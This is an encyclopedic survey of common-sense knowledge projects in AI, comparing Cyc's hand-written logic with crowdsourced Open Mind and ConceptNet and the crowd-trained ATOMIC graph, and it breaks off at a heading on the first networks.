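# Cyc compared with crowdsourced and learned common sense: Open Mind, ConceptNet, ATOMIC and DARPA's Machine Common Sense program

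## Cyc's case for having experts write common sense in logic

In artificial intelligence, common-sense knowledge means the everyday facts and expectations that nearly all people share and seldom state. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Computer programs lack this knowledge unless someone supplies it or they learn it. The oldest large attempt to supply it is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Its trained staff write everyday knowledge in formal logic. Later projects were all defined partly by contrast with Cyc. Open Mind Common Sense, and the ConceptNet network that grew out of it, collected plain English sentences from volunteers. ATOMIC and COMET trained neural networks on answers from paid crowds. From 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA funded systems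 that learn from experience or from the Web.

### Common-sense knowledge and knowledge bases

The peanut butter example comes from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), which adds that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, leave out such statements because writers can assume that every reader already knows them. Saying them aloud would confuse or insult the listener. Readers still rely on this kind of knowledge to understand text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar has not changed. Readers can tell which group is meant only because they know something about police and demonstrators.

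Nearly all of this knowledge is defeasible, meaning that it is typically true but can have exceptions. For example, people usually can't see each other's hearts, but a surgeon can. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a seemingly universal rule, that every person has a biological mother, who is a different and older person. This rule must have exceptions, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people. One counterexample makes a standard "for all" rule in logic false, so anyone who wants to write common sense in logic needs a way to handle exceptions.

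A knowledge base stores such knowledge in a form that a program can use. Each stored statement, whether a fact or a rule, is an assertion. Assertions take their vocabulary from an ontology, a fixed set of concepts and relations (such as person, event, parent of and located in), though Cyc's staff extend theirs when they need a new term. A simpler and now very common design is the knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts or events and whose labelled links are relations. A link written as start node, relation and end node is a triple, such as (horse, has part, head).

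### Lenat's argument

Lenat taught at Stanford in the years when expert systems, programs that apply specialists' if-then rules in a narrow field, were the pride of the discipline. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Douglas Lenat*, he recalled that these programs, like the robots and language programs of the time, had impressive early successes and then hit the same "brick wall". They were brittle, failing as soon as a case fell slightly outside what their authors had foreseen. An early account of the project by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, in *CYC*, proposed common sense and analogy as the remedy, both for brittleness and for the slowness of adding new knowledge. (DARPA later brought the charge of brittleness against hand-coded knowledge itself.)

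Lenat thought it circular to expect a machine to learn common sense by reading. To understand the sentence about the police, a program already needs the kind of knowledge it is supposed to get from reading. He saw the same problem in machine learning, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". He concluded that people would have to "prime the pump" by writing about a million axioms by hand. From the mid-1990s, the program would use those axioms to gather the rest from text. Lenat says he and his colleague Mary Shepherd gave the plan little chance of success but saw no alternative.

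The figure of a million came from a meeting at Stanford in 1984 with Marvin Minsky, Alan Kay and a few others. One participant reckoned that a child commits perhaps one thing to long-term memory every 30 seconds, and multiplied that rate over the first ten years of life. (With sixteen waking hours a day, that gives about seven million.) Another started from the number of words a fluent speaker knows. A third counted the statements in a short encyclopedia article on grebes, a kind of waterfowl, and multiplied by the number of articles. By Lenat's account, all the estimates came to about a million, which meant one or two centuries of work for one person. American companies, afraid of Japanese computing, had recently formed a research consortium in Austin. It offered Lenat ten times the staff he had at Stanford, and he moved there. In the mid-1990s he founded the company Cycorp to carry on the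 work.

The other half of the argument concerns the form of the knowledge. English can express almost anything, but a program has to derive consequences mechanically, and English conceals the structure that it would need. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, yet all Swedes share the king and do not share the mother. A human reader sorts this out by common sense, which is exactly what the machine lacks. Logic makes the difference visible in the order of the quantifiers:

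- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

A misreading of this kind might do little harm to a program that looks up single facts. But Cyc is meant to build arguments that can run to a hundred steps, where an early misreading spoils every later step.

### How staff write an assertion

Cyc's staff start by taking almost any passage and asking what its writer assumed the reader would know. To understand "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader must know that horses have heads and barns do not. Between "Fred Smith robbed the bank" and "He was sentenced to 20 years in prison", the reader infers an arrest, a trial and a verdict. Lenat's team also read tabloid headlines and asked why they did not believe them.

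The staff member then makes the statement as general as it can be while remaining true by default. "Different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Extending the statement beyond physical parts would be a mistake, because different objects often share an owner or a country of origin. Generalising saves a great deal of work. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million assertions. Cyc instead has one rule that any two biological groups have no members in common unless one group includes the other.

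Next comes the formal statement. Cyc's first notation resembled a knowledge graph, and Lenat found it awkward for a good deal of ordinary speech. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, which a single link between two nodes cannot do, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted..." puts one statement inside another. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a formal logical language with variables, quantifiers and statements about other statements. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, give the rule that croissants contain flour, which in CycL reads:

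`(implies (isa ?X Croissant) (ingredients ?X Flour))`

If a thing X is a croissant, then flour is among the ingredients of X.

Finally, the staff member places the assertion in one or more contexts, which Cycorp also calls microtheories. A context is a set of assertions and the assumptions under which they hold, for instance that the people concerned are healthy and sighted and that there is enough light. In the context of total darkness, "You cannot see anything" is true. It does not contradict the assertion about noses, because the two contexts assume different things. Anyone who moves an assertion from one context to the other must also bring the assumptions they don't share. A software tool flags older assertions that clash with a new one, and staff usually respond by separating the contexts more carefully. In the podcast interview, Lenat said that the team took about five years to accept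 that the knowledge base as a whole would never be consistent. The division into contexts keeps the system usable, because in standard logic a single contradiction makes it possible to prove anything.

### From assertions to conclusions

An inference engine is the program that derives new statements from the stored ones. Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The beginning of the reasoning needs two facts and two rules, here in ordinary logical notation:

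1. is-a(p, Person), or "p is a person".
2. daughter(p, d), or "d is p's daughter".
3. daughter(x, y) ⇒ parent(x, y), or "whoever has a daughter is her parent".
4. is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y), or "people love their children".

The engine first substitutes p for x and d for y in rule 3 and uses fact 2 to derive parent(p, d). It then makes the same substitution in rule 4 and uses fact 1 to derive loves(p, d). After about six more steps, using further rules about accomplishments, happiness and smiling, it derives the answer that p is smiling. The list of steps also serves as the explanation if a user asks why.

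Since some parents do not love their children, this is a strong argument but not a proof. Cyc collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. Lenat had tried giving each assertion a numerical certainty but stopped, because dozens of people were inventing figures such as 0.99982 for hundreds of thousands of rules, and differences in the last decimal places ended up determining which rule prevailed. Cyc's staff now state, where necessary, that one assertion is less likely than another. Lenat and Marcus concede that a long chain of usually true steps can still go wrong. Unambiguous notation prevents misreading, but not this kind of error. If each of a hundred steps held 99 percent of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about 37 percent of the time.

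Speed is another problem. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first thought the main problem was the search for correct inferences. A general theorem prover can in principle work on anything in CycL, but it is too slow to be practical. Cyc therefore keeps extra copies of its assertions in formats that suit special-purpose reasoners. One of these works out chains of "located in" ahead of time, so that checking whether Austin is in the Milky Way takes a single lookup. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc can therefore represent much more than it can derive. When it is too slow for a new application, the staff ask human experts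 what shortcuts they use, and often write another reasoner by hand.

### Volunteers and the Web

Lenat meant hand entry to be temporary. Around 2002 he told Computerworld, as quoted in *Natural Language Processing* (2012), that a new English interface would let millions of people add to Cyc. He expected 10 million assertions within a year and 100 million, his estimate of what a typical person knows, within five. Witbrock and colleagues give a count of 2.2 million by mid-2004.

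Cycorp found facts easy to collect but rules hard. Using a form-filling tool, lightly trained people, some of them volunteers, entered half a million assertions about terrorist attacks at an average of 96 an hour, though many were wrong. Another tool scanned web pages and suggested facts, such as what a café might sell. Reviewers checked 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414. Rules were harder because untrained people tended to confuse a kind of thing with one instance of it, and the interfaces meant to get rules from them worked slowly and poorly. Open Mind Common Sense had avoided this problem by asking its volunteers for plain English. Cycorp tried having a learning program induce rules from stored facts. Reviewers could judge about 20 of these an hour, and found 7.5 percent correct and another 35 percent in need of minor repairs. That yielded one or two correct rules an hour and seven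 to repair, while human experts had produced about three an hour in earlier trials. Almost all of Cyc's hand-written assertions are general rules, so producing rules was the main bottleneck.

*Searching for Common Sense* (Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that used Google to fill gaps in Cyc's knowledge base. The program picked a gap, such as the founder of an organisation, and converted it into search phrases such as "founded by". It parsed the results into CycL and discarded whatever the knowledge base already contained or could refute. The sculptor Auguste Rodin, for instance, could not have founded a group that began 72 years after his death. The program then turned each surviving candidate back into English, searched again, and kept only those whose wording appeared on a web page. A person reviewed the remaining candidates.

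One run produced 1,016 candidate facts, of which 61 were both new and confirmed by the second search. The reviewer found 32 of the 61 correct. The paper also reports 77 "novel, correct facts", but that total includes 45 false candidates that the program had rightly rejected. Cyc's existing knowledge supplied the questions, restricted what could count as an answer, and identified 384 candidates as already known. It ruled out only four candidates as implausible, while the second Google search ruled out 566. The new facts were things like founding dates, which people do write down and which are hardly common sense. Matuszek and colleagues wrote that Cyc's original promise, a basis for learning from language as humans do, had "not yet been fulfilled".

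*Automated Population of Cyc*, a follow-up by Shah, Schneider and colleagues, describes a program that searched the web for facts about 413 terrorist groups. The program retrieved 1,045 candidates and validated 324 by itself, and human reviewers accepted 156 of those, or 48 percent. The reviewers accepted a candidate if it was a reasonable reading of the web page, which is an easier standard to meet than truth. In one failure, a page placed a suburb "in Ku Klux Klan country", and the program interpreted this as the suburb being inside the organisation. Shah and colleagues planned a game in which untrained volunteers would accept or reject simple facts, and agreement among enough players would count as further verification. Cycorp built such a game, called FACTory.

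### Size, cost and present state

Outsiders have also counted Cyc's assertions, including Push Singh and colleagues in their 2002 paper on Open Mind Common Sense, and Hugo Liu and Singh in a 2004 paper on ConceptNet. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research, gives the most recent full estimate.

| Date | Assertions | Concepts | Effort or cost so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
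| 1995 | about 1 million | about 100,000 | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | | 15 years, several tens of millions of dollars | Singh and colleagues |
| 2003 | 1.6 million | 118,000 | | Hugo Liu and Singh |
| mid-2004 | 2.2 million | 250,000 | | Witbrock and colleagues |
| 2005 | 3.2 million | 280,000 | | Matuszek and colleagues |
| 2023 | tens of millions | | 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |
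| 2025 | about 30 million | | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Yuxi Liu |

The counts are rough. Computerworld's figure from around 2002 was 3 million, twice that of Singh and colleagues. Lenat called the exact number a red herring because one good general rule can replace a million narrow ones. The cost estimates are no more certain. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) cites a 2018 estimate by Paulheim of $120 million in total, or $5.71 per statement, and Yuxi Liu's figures work out at a little under $7. Cycorp says on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade, which is hard to reconcile with "several tens of millions" after fifteen years.

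The table shows that the 1984 plan underestimated how many assertions Cyc would need. The plan called for a million in one or two person-centuries, or 5,000 to 10,000 per person per year. The staff wrote thirty million in 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 per person per year. That was faster than Lenat had promised, though some of the later assertions were specialised business knowledge and perhaps easier to write. Lenat said in the podcast interview that everyone's estimate at the Stanford meeting had been too low by a factor of ten.

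Outsiders can't easily tell whether Cyc has the common sense its builders wanted. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus's complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, capacities and limitations. Marcus later joined Lenat in recommending Cyc's methods as a complement to language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text.

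Cycorp has supported itself mostly by selling services. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) described a company of Lenat and 54 employees whose paid work funded the knowledge base. The magazine's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported on Lucid, a new company that was selling applications of Cyc and had helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. In the podcast interview, Lenat said that the common-sense part was nearly finished and that most new entries concerned particular customers' fields, such as one hospital's procedures or clogged oil pipes.

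Lenat died in 2023. In 2025 Yuxi Liu judged Cyc a failure because it had never started learning by itself, as Lenat had repeatedly forecast it would. That judgment is fair by the 1984 plan, but Lenat based his claim to be nearly done on how much of what people take for granted the staff had written down. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes the project as continuing and Lenat's old question, how far one could get with something simpler than Cyc, as still unsettled. It also notes that machine translation, spelling correction and speech understanding, which Lenat had in mind as uses for Cyc, have since improved greatly. In September 2026 Cycorp's website was offering "Machine Reasoning AI" for hospital operations and supply chains.

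## Open Mind and ConceptNet: asking the public in plain English

Cyc paid trained staff to write down things that nearly everyone knows. Push Singh, a doctoral student in Marvin Minsky's group at the MIT Media Lab, proposed asking the public instead. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) starts from the observation that "every ordinary person has common sense". A project to record medical knowledge has to find doctors willing to spare the time, but almost anyone is qualified to supply common sense, and the Web had put millions of people within reach. The amount of knowledge required had discouraged most researchers, but it might be manageable if enough people each contributed a little.

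Singh and colleagues built a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where anyone could enter common-sense knowledge. MIT Media Lab's *Common sense for artificial intelligence* dates the project to 1999 and counts it among the first uses of crowdsourcing, the collection of knowledge from many non-experts. By early 2002, about 8,000 people had entered 400,000 items. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) reports 700,000 sentences from 14,000 people, and Ethan Zuckerman, who heard Singh speak in 2005, noted 750,000 from 16,000. The average stayed at about fifty items per person, so the total grew only as fast as new people joined.

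### Why the team stored English

The team considered CycL both as the language volunteers would type and as the format for storing their contributions, and rejected it for both. Singh did not expect the average visitor to learn a formal language and a vast ontology to enter facts such as "cats are mammals". A program could in principle translate volunteers' sentences into Cyc's ontology for storage, but it would have to resolve every ambiguity, and Singh noted that this had "proven daunting even for the Cyc project".

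Singh therefore proposed to leave the knowledge in English and have programs reason with English sentences. Such a system can store anything people can say. Nobody has to design or learn an ontology, and reasoning can begin before a program has determined exactly what a sentence means.

Lenat objected that English conceals the structure a program needs. Singh's program, Reformulator, addresses this by rewriting unclear sentences as clearer ones. "The chicken is ready to eat" becomes either "The chicken is ready to eat something" or "The chicken is ready to be eaten". To choose between two senses of a word such as "president", the program compares the words around it with the words on web pages about each kind of president. Singh called this method far from perfect and thought ambiguous sentence structure was even harder to resolve, because doing so generally takes more context and more common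 sense. This is the circle Lenat had described, in which a program needs common sense to understand the sentences that are supposed to supply it, so storing English only postpones the problem.

English can also express the same fact in many ways. An inference rule written for "a cat is a kind of mammal" will miss "cats are mammals". Singh considered allowing only one standard wording, but expected volunteers to be nearly as unwilling to learn it as to learn an ontology. Reformulator instead uses paraphrase rules, which someone has to write.

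### Minsky's influence and his doubts

Several of the project's ideas came from Minsky, who had also been at the 1984 meeting with Lenat. Minsky (2000) argued in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* that there is no best way to represent knowledge. A program with only one representation gets stuck when that representation fails, whereas a person tries another. He wanted one system to contain logic, stories, neural networks, plain English and several other forms, and knowledge about when to use each.

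Minsky also thought that people reason mostly by analogy. In one of his examples, Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank and is disappointed when it makes no sound. Minsky thought a reader was more likely to understand the disappointment by recalling a similar event than by deriving it from the physics of coins. He doubted that anyone could break such knowledge into many small axioms.

Liu and Singh quote a 1998 interview in which Minsky estimated that common sense involves "maybe 30 or 60 million things", stored so that a new event brings analogies to mind. (The copy in Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With* has 30 or 50 million.) His example was a suitcase, which a person can also see as something to stand on while changing a light bulb. Even the lower figure is thirty times the estimate from the 1984 meeting. Collecting 30 million items would take 600,000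 volunteers if each typed fifty and no two typed the same one.

Minsky had doubts about getting this knowledge from the Web. In the 2000 article he imagined a system with "millions of helpers all over the Net" and raised several problems. One was that nobody has ever recorded much of our common sense, because it seemed too obvious to describe. Open Mind addresses this well by asking people for exactly the things they would not otherwise write. Another was that a machine cannot learn something until it has a suitable way to represent it, and the project was betting that English would be adequate.

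### What the volunteers typed

In 2002 the site offered about 25 activities, each meant to draw out a particular kind of knowledge. Many used templates with a blank to fill in:

- A hammer is for ___.
- People want ___.
- The effect of eating a sandwich is ___.
- Somewhere you find a bed is ___.

Other activities accepted free text. One showed volunteers a two-sentence story, "Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor." They replied that Bob wanted to feel better, that people with colds sneeze, and that the doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck. Volunteers also described photographs and wrote short stories to illustrate a fact, such as that flashlights light up places.

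Templates produced clearer sentences, which programs could parse more easily. Singh kept free text as well, because he worried that templates would collect only the kinds of knowledge their designers had thought of. His worry had some basis, since a third of the first 400,000 items fitted none of the 90 or so text patterns the team used to sort them. But a program can do little with a sentence it cannot parse, and the second Open Mind system, which Singh and colleagues described in their other 2002 paper, moved towards templates.

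### "My cat is sick"

Singh demonstrated reasoning in English with a search engine for people who type in their problem and not the thing they need. From the query "My cat is sick" and six stored sentences, Reformulator reasons as follows, slightly shortened:

1. My cat is sick, and a cat is a kind of pet. So my pet is sick.
2. People care about their pets, and I am a person. So I care about my pets, and I want them to be healthy.
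3. A veterinarian helps sick pets. So a veterinarian makes sick pets healthy.
4. From these three results, I want to call a veterinarian.
5. A veterinarian is a kind of person, so calling one is a concrete action. The program searches for "call a veterinarian".

As with Cyc, the steps serve as an explanation too. They depend only partly on the volunteers, who can supply sentences like "a cat is a kind of pet". They also depend on eight rules that Singh supplied, some of them crude. One rule turns "I care about X" into "I want X to be healthy", whatever X is.

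Singh's printed chain also has a gap. The stored sentence is that a veterinarian helps sick *animals*, but step 3 uses sick *pets*. No stored sentence states that pets are animals, and none of the eight rules permits the substitution. A human reader hardly notices, because it is common sense that pets are animals. A theorem prover working in CycL would have stopped there until someone added the missing assertion.

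### From a sentence to a network

ConceptNet, which Hugo Liu and Singh built from the volunteers' sentences, is more restrictive than ordinary English. It is a knowledge graph whose nodes are short English phrases, such as "lime" or "buy food". In version 2.0, from 2004, each link is labeled with one of twenty relations. Programs build the whole network automatically.

Suppose a volunteer types "A lime is a sour fruit". The program compares the sentence with about fifty extraction rules, which are text patterns written to suit the templates. It extracts IsA(lime, fruit), Liu and Singh's notation for the triple (lime, IsA, fruit). Because an adjective stands before "fruit", the program also infers PropertyOf(lime, sour).

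The program then normalises the wording so that variants of a statement match. It corrects spelling, drops words such as "a" and "the", and reduces "apples" to "apple" and "were" to "be". It merges duplicates and records how many times volunteers made each statement, which was 17 for the statement that a horse is a mammal.

The last stage adds links that no volunteer typed. For example, apples, bananas and peaches are all sweet fruits. If most of the fruits in the network are sweet, the program assigns the property to the parent node by adding PropertyOf(fruit, sweet). It labels the new link as inferred and gives it less weight than one that a volunteer stated. The network now lists fruit as sweet and limes as sour, which is reasonable for defeasible knowledge. But no link marks limes as an exception, so a program that applied the properties of fruit to every kind of fruit would make limes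 both sweet and sour.

ConceptNet's main method of search, spreading activation, avoids such deductions. The program activates one node, and the activation spreads outward along the links. How strongly it reaches another node depends on the distance and on the number and strength of the paths between them. If each link passed on half of what it received, for instance, a node two links away would get a quarter through one path and a half through two. A search that starts from "accomplice", "habit", "suspect" and "gun" together arrives at "robbery". A developer can also give each relation its own weight. To guess what happens next, for example, the search can follow only links that lead forward in time.

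The same links support a simple kind of analogy. Two nodes count as analogous if they share enough links. Apple and cherry, for example, are both red, sweet and fruit. Students at the Media Lab could build applications on this within a semester. One early program was a phrasebook that offered phrases about waiters and menus when a user entered "restaurant".

### What the judges found

For their 2002 paper, Singh and colleagues had human judges rate a sample of the Open Mind sentences. According to Liu and Singh's summary, the judges rated 75 percent of the items as largely true, 82 percent as largely objective, 85 percent as largely making sense and 84 percent as things a person would know by high school. Singh told Zuckerman he was pleasantly surprised at how little bogus data came in. Zuckerman suspected that vandals had little motive because it was hard for anyone to see what they had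 posted.

Liu and Singh had five judges rate ConceptNet 1.2, a version from about 2003. Each judge looked up 100 concepts, 10 that all five shared and 90 of their own choosing, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the results were fairly comprehensive averaged 3.40, with large differences between concepts. The statement that they included wrong, nonsensical or irrelevant material averaged 1.24, close to strong disagreement. ConceptNet lacked 11.3 percent of the concepts the judges tried.

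The network therefore seems cleaner than the sentences behind it, probably because garbage seldom fits an extraction rule. The figure for missing concepts is probably too low because, as Liu and Singh point out, people asked for a common-sense concept tend to give the most stereotypical examples, which volunteers are most likely to have covered.

### As large as Cyc?

Liu and Singh credit both Cyc in 2003 and ConceptNet 2.0 with 1.6 million assertions. If the counts were comparable, volunteers would have matched in four years what Cyc's staff had written in nearly twenty. Most of ConceptNet's total, however, is of one kind:

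| Kind of assertion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic association | 1,250,000 | wedding dress, veil |
| Function | 115,000 | a fireplace is for burning wood |
| Ability | 104,000 | a dentist can pull a tooth |
| Things and their properties | 52,000 | bacon is made of pig |
| Events and their parts | 38,000 | you open the envelope before reading a letter |
| Place | 36,000 | an army is found in a war |
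| Motives and desires | 34,000 | people play games to compete |
| Cause | 17,000 | sweating makes you want a shower |

The generic associations, which Liu and Singh call k-lines after Minsky's term, record little more than that two concepts are related. Some came from volunteers' sentences that fitted none of the specific relations. The program generated about half a million on its own, such as the link from "buy food" to "buy". The judges saw none of them because they were not in version 1.2. Without the generic associations, ConceptNet had about 400,000 assertions, a quarter as many as Cyc, and one general rule in Cyc can cover many individual facts. Liu and Singh caution that the numbers are "at best a tenuous dimension of comparison".

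They argue that the two systems suit different purposes. In their view, Cyc excels at careful deduction from precisely stated questions. To use it on an e-mail or a news story, a developer must first translate the text into CycL, and in 2004 Cyc's full content was not available to the public. ConceptNet was free and took ordinary text as input. Its large number of loose associations helps with judgments of relevance, such as whether the "chips" in a sentence about lunch are potato chips or computer chips.

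### Davis and Marcus's criticism

In a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus gave crowdsourcing some credit. When they queried ConceptNet for things made of wood, the top results were mostly sensible, including tables, chairs and pencils. For the same query, a system that mined its facts from the Web returned "this one" and "all". But they complained that volunteers do not draw the distinctions that reliable reasoning needs, and won't work out a systematic theory of time or space.

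Davis and Marcus illustrated this with a small piece of ConceptNet about food. "Cook" is a person in one link and an activity in another. A cook and a cake are both "used for" satisfying hunger, so a robot might treat the cook as food. Some links always hold and others hold only occasionally, but nothing marks which are which. A restaurant is for satisfying hunger and also for making money, but a link between two nodes can't record that the customer gets the meal and the owner gets the money. Lenat had dropped Cyc's early network notation because of the same limitation. They thought professionals could repair all this afterwards, but only at enormous cost.

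The best reply is that ConceptNet's users mostly want to interpret text, which is ambiguous in the same way. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, defend ambiguous nodes because programs can easily match them to natural language. There is also evidence that ConceptNet helps. The project's team, in ConceptNet (2018), reported on SemEval, a yearly contest that tests language programs on unseen questions. In one task, programs answered questions about short stories, and about half of the answers were not in the text. For example, programs had to decide whether the narrator of a story about visiting a sauna sat on the floor or on a bench. The winning program looked up how ConceptNet connected the words of the story, the question and each answer, and fed the results to a neural network.

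Another task was to recognise how two similar words differ in meaning. Five of the eight best entries used ConceptNet. They scored between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a simple baseline and 0.90 for people. One entry with no listed knowledge base reached 0.73, so ConceptNet was useful but not necessary.

This reply works for programs that need hints about which ideas belong together, but not for the robot, which has to know that people eat cakes and do not eat cooks. Cyc's staff write such distinctions down, but without a published evaluation, outsiders could not tell how much more reliable the extra care had made Cyc's reasoning.

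### ConceptNet beside word vectors

By 2017 most of ConceptNet's links no longer came from its own volunteers. Version 5.5 contained 21 million links in many languages, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. Other links came from Open Mind, from games that collect common knowledge, and from OpenCyc, a free portion of Cyc that supplied a hierarchy of concepts. Speer and colleagues say that much of ConceptNet's character still comes from Open Mind and the games, which supplied links such as "a car is used for driving".

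They used the network to improve word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the company a word keeps in text, so that related words end up close together. The method, called retrofitting, moves each vector towards those of its neighbours in ConceptNet by making this sum as small as possible:

`Σᵢ [ αᵢ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]`

Here q̂ᵢ is the vector that word i got from text, qᵢ is its new vector, and j runs over the words linked to it. The first term penalises distance from the word's old vector, and the second penalises distance from its neighbours' new vectors, with a larger β for a stronger link. Each word's new vector is a weighted average of its old one and its neighbours' new ones. A word that never occurred in the text has α = 0, so its vector depends only on its neighbours.

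Speer and colleagues found that the combined vectors measured how related two words are more accurately than any others they tested. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, the combined vectors scored 56.1 percent, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The best vectors built from text alone scored 48.6 percent, and the average applicant scored 57.0 percent.

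Vectors built with ConceptNet did not help with choosing the sensible ending to a four-sentence story. They scored 59.4 percent, which was little better than guessing and no better than ordinary vectors, while people get nearly all of these right. Speer and colleagues thought any good vectors would reach about 59 percent simply because a story's ending tends to resemble the rest of it. Their method measures only how related words are and ignores the labels on ConceptNet's links, so it cannot distinguish what a thing is for from what it causes. Later researchers trained neural networks on the labelled triples themselves.

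ConceptNet 5.8, released in 2020, mainly made the system easier to maintain. The project's website, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, offers the data free under an open licence. The site no longer collects sentences about everyday objects from visitors, and it recommends Wiktionary to anyone who wants to add a word.

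## ATOMIC and COMET: training a network on crowd answers

In February 2018 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, pledged $125 million over three years to the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), which he had founded in 2014. Part of the money was for Project Alexandria, a new attempt to give programs common sense. According to AI2's *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence to Pursue Common Sense for AI* (2018), the project would combine the institute's work on reading, language and vision into one large source of knowledge and find new ways to crowdsource common sense. Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive, said that no system then in use could reliably answer questions such as whether socks put in a drawer will still be there tomorrow.

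Allen had been one of Cyc's investors, but he now said that the early work on common sense had stalled. The announcement also quotes Gary Marcus, five years before his paper with Lenat. Marcus said there had been only one serious large-scale effort, clearly meaning Cyc, and that it was time for a fresh approach.

In an article in Communications of the ACM, Yejin Choi, who led the institute's research on common sense, said that other researchers could not easily assess Cyc because it was proprietary. She also thought that its abstract notation made it hard for anyone else to interpret or extend, and that ordinary language can express far more than logical forms can. Lenat said in the same article that the field outside Cycorp was "sort of stuck back where Marvin Minsky was in 1965". He repeated the objection that had led Cyc's team to CycL, that simple links cannot represent what people believe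 about each other's beliefs.

### What the older resources lacked

Choi's group built ATOMIC, a knowledge graph of everyday events. In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) argued that earlier resources mostly record what things are and contain little about how and why things happen. They checked this on the free portion of Cyc, OpenCyc, which had about two million facts. By their count, 99.8 percent of its relations were taxonomic, definitional or concerned with formatting text. A typical entry classifies an associate's degree in engineering as a kind of associate's degree. OpenCyc contained only 0.42 percent of ATOMIC's events, or about a hundred. ConceptNet contained a quarter of them, but only about 1 percent of its links dealt with things like causes and motives.

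These figures are less damaging to Cyc than they look. Sap and colleagues could examine only what Cycorp had released, and almost all of the full system's hand-written assertions are general rules. ConceptNet's 1 percent is low partly because most of its links by then came from a dictionary.

They also argued that extracting the missing knowledge from text would leave gaps because of reporting bias, the systematic difference between what people write about, and how often, and what happens in the world. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe. It returns tens of millions of pages on related questions but none on that one, because everybody knows the answer. Sap and colleagues therefore put their questions to people directly, as Open Mind had done, but paid them more than $12 an hour.

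### Nine questions about a compliment

ATOMIC links an event, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", to short phrases through nine if-then relations. In the relation names, "x" stands for PersonX and "o" for others. Two rows of the table use another event, "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee".

| Relation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | why X did it | to be nice |
| xNeed | what X had to do first | put the coffee in the filter (coffee) |
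| xAttr | how people would describe X | caring |
| xReact | how X feels afterwards | good |
| xWant | what X wants to do next | chat with Y |
| xEffect | what happens to X | gets thanked (coffee) |
| oReact | how others feel | flattered |
| oWant | what others want to do next | compliment X back |
| oEffect | what happens to others | Y smiles |

The first row gives the triple (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, xIntent, to be nice). All such triples are defeasible. For example, people also pay compliments to sell something. The event need not mention the "others". If Alex calls for help, someone will probably answer.

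The labels PersonX and PersonY show who is who, as the variables do in Cyc's rules. "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" have very different consequences.

### Collecting the answers

Sap and colleagues took 24,313 common events from stories, books, a Google collection of frequent phrases and Wiktionary's idioms. They replaced details that were too rare with a blank, as in "PersonX drinks ___ in the morning". If an event involved several people, three workers decided which mention referred to whom, and the researchers kept the event only if two workers agreed.

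Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then filled in a form about each event, with questions such as whether PersonX typically needs to do anything beforehand. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers in their own words. Sap and colleagues chose free text over a fixed list of categories for much the same reasons as Singh.

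The result was 877,108 triples, or about 36 per event. Other workers then judged a sample and accepted 86.2 percent as valid. They accepted 95 percent of the answers about how PersonX feels, but only 78 percent of those about what PersonX is like. If the average holds for the whole graph, about 120,000 triples are wrong or doubtful.

ATOMIC is a sparsely connected graph. Only 47,356 of its 309,515 nodes appear more than once, so a program that follows a link from an event will usually reach a phrase with no further links. ATOMIC by itself therefore mostly supports one step of inference, whereas Cyc's inference engine joins rules into long chains.

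### The first networks

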